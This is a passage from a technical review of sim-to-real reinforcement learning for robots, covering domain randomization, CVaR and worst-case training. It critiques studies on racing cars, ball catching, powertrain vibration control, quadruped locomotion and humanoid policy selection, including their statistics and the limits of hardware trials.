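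The chosen policy was trained with only slight friction randomization, with a standard deviation of 2 per cent. On the real car it averaged 5.77 seconds per lap, compared with 5.80 for a controller that planned with the same vehicle model and 5.94 for an expert human driver. Its lead over the planning controller was less than one standard error, and the planning controller strayed less from the track. Neither racing study tested a policy trained for the worst case or for CVaR.

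### Two hundred balls under one action

*Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates many sets of parameters at once, rather than one per episode. The task is to catch a ball on a flat plate attached to a robot arm. In training, up to 200 balls with different sizes, friction and bounciness start from the same position and respond to the same plate movements. A network compresses their positions and velocities into a short list of numbers, which the policy uses to choose the next movement. On the real robot, the network receives the position and velocity of only the one ball that the cameras see.

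The reward is the average over the balls, so this is still average-case training. Since each action has 200 outcomes, rewarding the average of the worst 20 instead would be a small change, but Ren and colleagues tested neither that nor a worst-case version.

They released each of four kinds of ball five times from each of three ramps. The policy trained with 200 balls caught 41 of 60, a policy trained with one ball at a time caught 8, and a hand-written controller caught 3. These differences are far too large to be chance, but simulating the balls together may not be the cause, because the 200-ball policy also had a pretrained encoder and was trained on many more ball movements.

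In a simulated test with noisy observations, single-ball training succeeded in 55 per cent of attempts and training with sets of 50 balls succeeded in 89 per cent. Single-ball training reached 73 per cent when it had as many ball interactions as training with the sets, so the additional experience accounts for about half of this gain.

On the real arm, the single-ball policy reacted to errors in the estimated ball position with jerky movements that knocked the ball away or hit the robot's power limit. Its training varied the balls but apparently not the observation errors. It would be useful to add such errors to single-ball training as a further comparison.

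### A learned correction to a linear controller

Linear control theory can give a learner a better starting point. Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, reduced vibration on a test bench that imitates a car's powertrain. Backlash, the play between connected parts, makes this difficult because it lets the parts separate and then collide. An H2 controller, which minimizes an average quadratic cost as LQG does, supplies most of the control input, and a neural network adds a limited correction. The network is trained to maximize the average return over simulators whose masses, damping and backlash vary by up to 50 per cent.

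The table gives tracking errors, with the standard deviation in brackets for the random simulators. In the extreme simulators, every varied quantity is at one end of its range.

| Controller | 100 random simulators | Extreme simulators | Bench, normal backlash | Bench, 50 per cent more backlash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H2 alone | 0.65 (0.50) | 1.67 | 0.263 | 0.369 |
| Randomized policy alone | 0.95 (0.34) | 1.48 | 0.400 | 0.546 |
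| H2 with learned correction | 0.70 (0.31) | 1.09 | 0.234 | 0.361 |

On the bench, the randomized policy alone had about 50 per cent more error than the H2 controller. The two combined had 11 per cent less error than H2 with normal backlash and 2 per cent less with more backlash. The figures for the policy alone and for the combination are averages over five separately trained policies, all run on the bench. Yonezawa and colleagues do not report how much the H2 result varies between runs, so the 2 per cent difference could be noise.

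Across the random simulators, the H2 controller has the lowest average error, but its error also varies the most. This is consistent with average-case training, because the training cost is based on squared error, which averages about 0.67 for H2 and 0.59 for the combination. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so minimizing the average cost can favour a controller that is slightly worse in most simulators but much better in the bad ones.

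Yonezawa and colleagues also prove that the learned correction cannot make the motion grow without limit if the model error is bounded. But an error in mass or damping has a larger effect as the motion grows, so this assumption holds only within a limited operating region. They argue that H-infinity control would need a conservative design to handle backlash, but they did not test H-infinity control or CVaR training.

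### Choosing the risk level on the robot

Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, ran CVaR-trained policies on hardware. They maximize the mean return subject to a minimum CVaR. During training, this minimum tracks the α-quantile of the current returns. The CVaR can't exceed that quantile, so the constraint keeps pushing the policy to improve its worst episodes. Unlike EPOpt, the method doesn't discard good episodes, which still contribute to the mean.

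Trials on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, compared two risk levels with ordinary average-case PPO. All the policies had been trained on flat ground with the same randomization of joint properties and sensor noise. The real tests included a ramp and artificial grass with soft cones hidden underneath. To succeed on the grass, the robot had to stay up and follow commands for 80 seconds.

| Policy | Ramp: success | Ramp: reward per second | Grass: success | Grass: reward per second |
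|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 55% | 0.95 | 85% | 1.01 |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 70% | 1.32 | 60% | 1.14 |
| PPO | 30% | 1.18 | 55% | 1.09 |

The best risk level depended on the terrain. On flat ground, all three policies always succeeded, and PPO earned the highest reward. The most cautious policy was best at staying upright on the grass, but it sometimes failed to climb the ramp.

Zeng and Dixit report 15 trials per condition, but most of their success rates are impossible with 15 trials, though consistent with 20. With either number, PPO's success rate on the ramp is more than two standard errors below that of the α = 0.25 policy. The hardware tests had no worst-case baseline, and they compared their method with other CVaR methods only in simulation.

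The robot could also choose a policy after deployment. A bandit algorithm tries each policy briefly, then repeatedly selects the one whose average reward could plausibly be highest given the results so far. In seven trials per terrain, it settled on PPO on flat ground and on α = 0.25 on the ramp within two minutes. On the grass, it rejected the α = 0.05 policy, which had the highest success rate, and split its choices between the other two.

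The bandit selects policies by their average reward over short episodes, which brings back the average-case objective. The ranking might have been different over a whole 80-second trial on the grass. Multiplying each policy's reward rate by its average time before failure gives about 78 points for α = 0.05, 67 for α = 0.25 and 70 for PPO. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that their bandit does not favour safer policies that earn less reward. The bandit also has to run the riskier policies on the robot to learn how well they perform, which is acceptable only if a fall does little damage.

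### Choosing among finished policies

A single training run produces many versions of a policy, and their average reward keeps fluctuating after it stops rising. Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, try to predict which version will do best on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. They train on expected reward as usual and apply a worst-case calculation only to the finished policies.

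They run each version in simulation and record the distribution of the quantities that determine its reward, such as torso tilt and joint speed. The version's score is its lowest average reward under any distribution within a distance k of the recorded one. They describe k as a limit on the KL divergence, but they actually use a chi-square ball. The ball contains distributions over what the robot does, not over simulator parameters. This scoring penalizes a policy more when its reward varies a lot from moment to moment.

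Khor and Weng compared several predicted rankings of 13 policies that stepped in place with the policies' real ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The ranking by training reward had a negative correlation with the real one. The rankings from ordinary simulation and from simulation with a learned attacker both had correlations below 0.25. The ranking by worst-case score reached 0.55 with the best value of k, but Khor and Weng could identify that value only by comparing the scores with the real results. With 13 policies, the standard error of a rank correlation is about 0.3, so the improvement could be due to chance.

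Another five policies walked over foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. Simulation with random forces already predicted their exact order under the full reward. Under a reward for stability alone, the correlation between the simulated and real rankings was −0.3, and using worst-case scores raised it to as much as 0.9. A random order of five policies would reach 0.9 or more about 4 per cent of the time, and 0.9 was the best result from several values of k.

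Khor and Weng also state a theorem that the worst-case ranking is always at least as reliable as the ordinary one, however the simulator differs from the robot. A counterexample is a perfect simulator in which one policy earns 0 or 20 with equal probability and another always earns 9. The ordinary averages, 10 and 9, rank the policies correctly, but with k = 0.25 the worst-case scores are 5 and 9, which reverses the order. Khor and Weng prove that an upper limit on the prediction error is smaller for the worst-case score, then wrongly infer that the error itself is smaller.

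### Effects outside the simulated family

Hardware trials can reveal problems that no value of the simulator parameters would reproduce. Czechmanowski and colleagues trained one policy to set the car's wheel speed directly and another to set how fast the wheel speed changed. The two performed about equally well in simulation. On the real car, the first often left the track by more than 20 centimetres and could not complete ten laps without crashing. A policy trained without simulated motor and steering lag did transfer, but its laps were 18 per cent slower than those of the policy trained with it.

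In the powertrain experiment, the randomized policy alone left a steady error on the bench. Yonezawa and colleagues attribute this mainly to friction or similar effects missing from the training simulators. Varying the masses and backlash in training had not prepared the policy for these effects.

Randomization can still help outside the training family. The general drone policy flew the 3-inch drone, although that drone was apparently outside the policy's training ranges. In training, each motor's effect on roll was within 50 units of a common value, so no two motors could differ by more than 100. On the real drone, Ferede and colleagues measured values from 479 to 650, a difference of 171.

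Zeng and Dixit's results on the ramp and grass are direct hardware evidence that a CVaR constraint can improve robustness to conditions missing from training. But the more cautious of the two CVaR policies did worse on the ramp, so lowering α did not reliably increase protection.

### What hardware trials miss

Engineers often change a robot or its controller after seeing it fail. Ferede and colleagues added gel pads after propeller vibrations overloaded a drone's accelerometer. Ren and colleagues tuned the real arm's controller gains to match its behaviour in simulation, and Xie and colleagues chose some of their motor settings by experiment. These steps are sensible, but the final scores then measure a system from which the engineers had already removed some failures.

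The scores can also hide falls and crashes. Ferede and colleagues report crash rates for simulated flights, but only rewards, gates and speeds for real ones. Khor and Weng rank their humanoid policies by average reward, which does not show how often each one fell.

Even with complete reporting, there are far too few trials to rule out rare failures. By the same bound as for simulated draws, three successful flights are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 63 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, and 15 successful walks with a rate of up to 18 per cent. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 50 hours of trials without a failure, at one trial a minute.

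More trials on the same robot would provide little evidence about other machines. A policy that fails only on the one robot in a thousand with a particular combination of heavy torso and weak motors may never fail that way on an ordinary robot, however long the test lasts. These studies each used a single robot or test bench, apart from the two drones. None of them included a hardware test of a policy trained for the worst simulator parameters, so they don't show whether such training would have prevented failures that the other policies still had.
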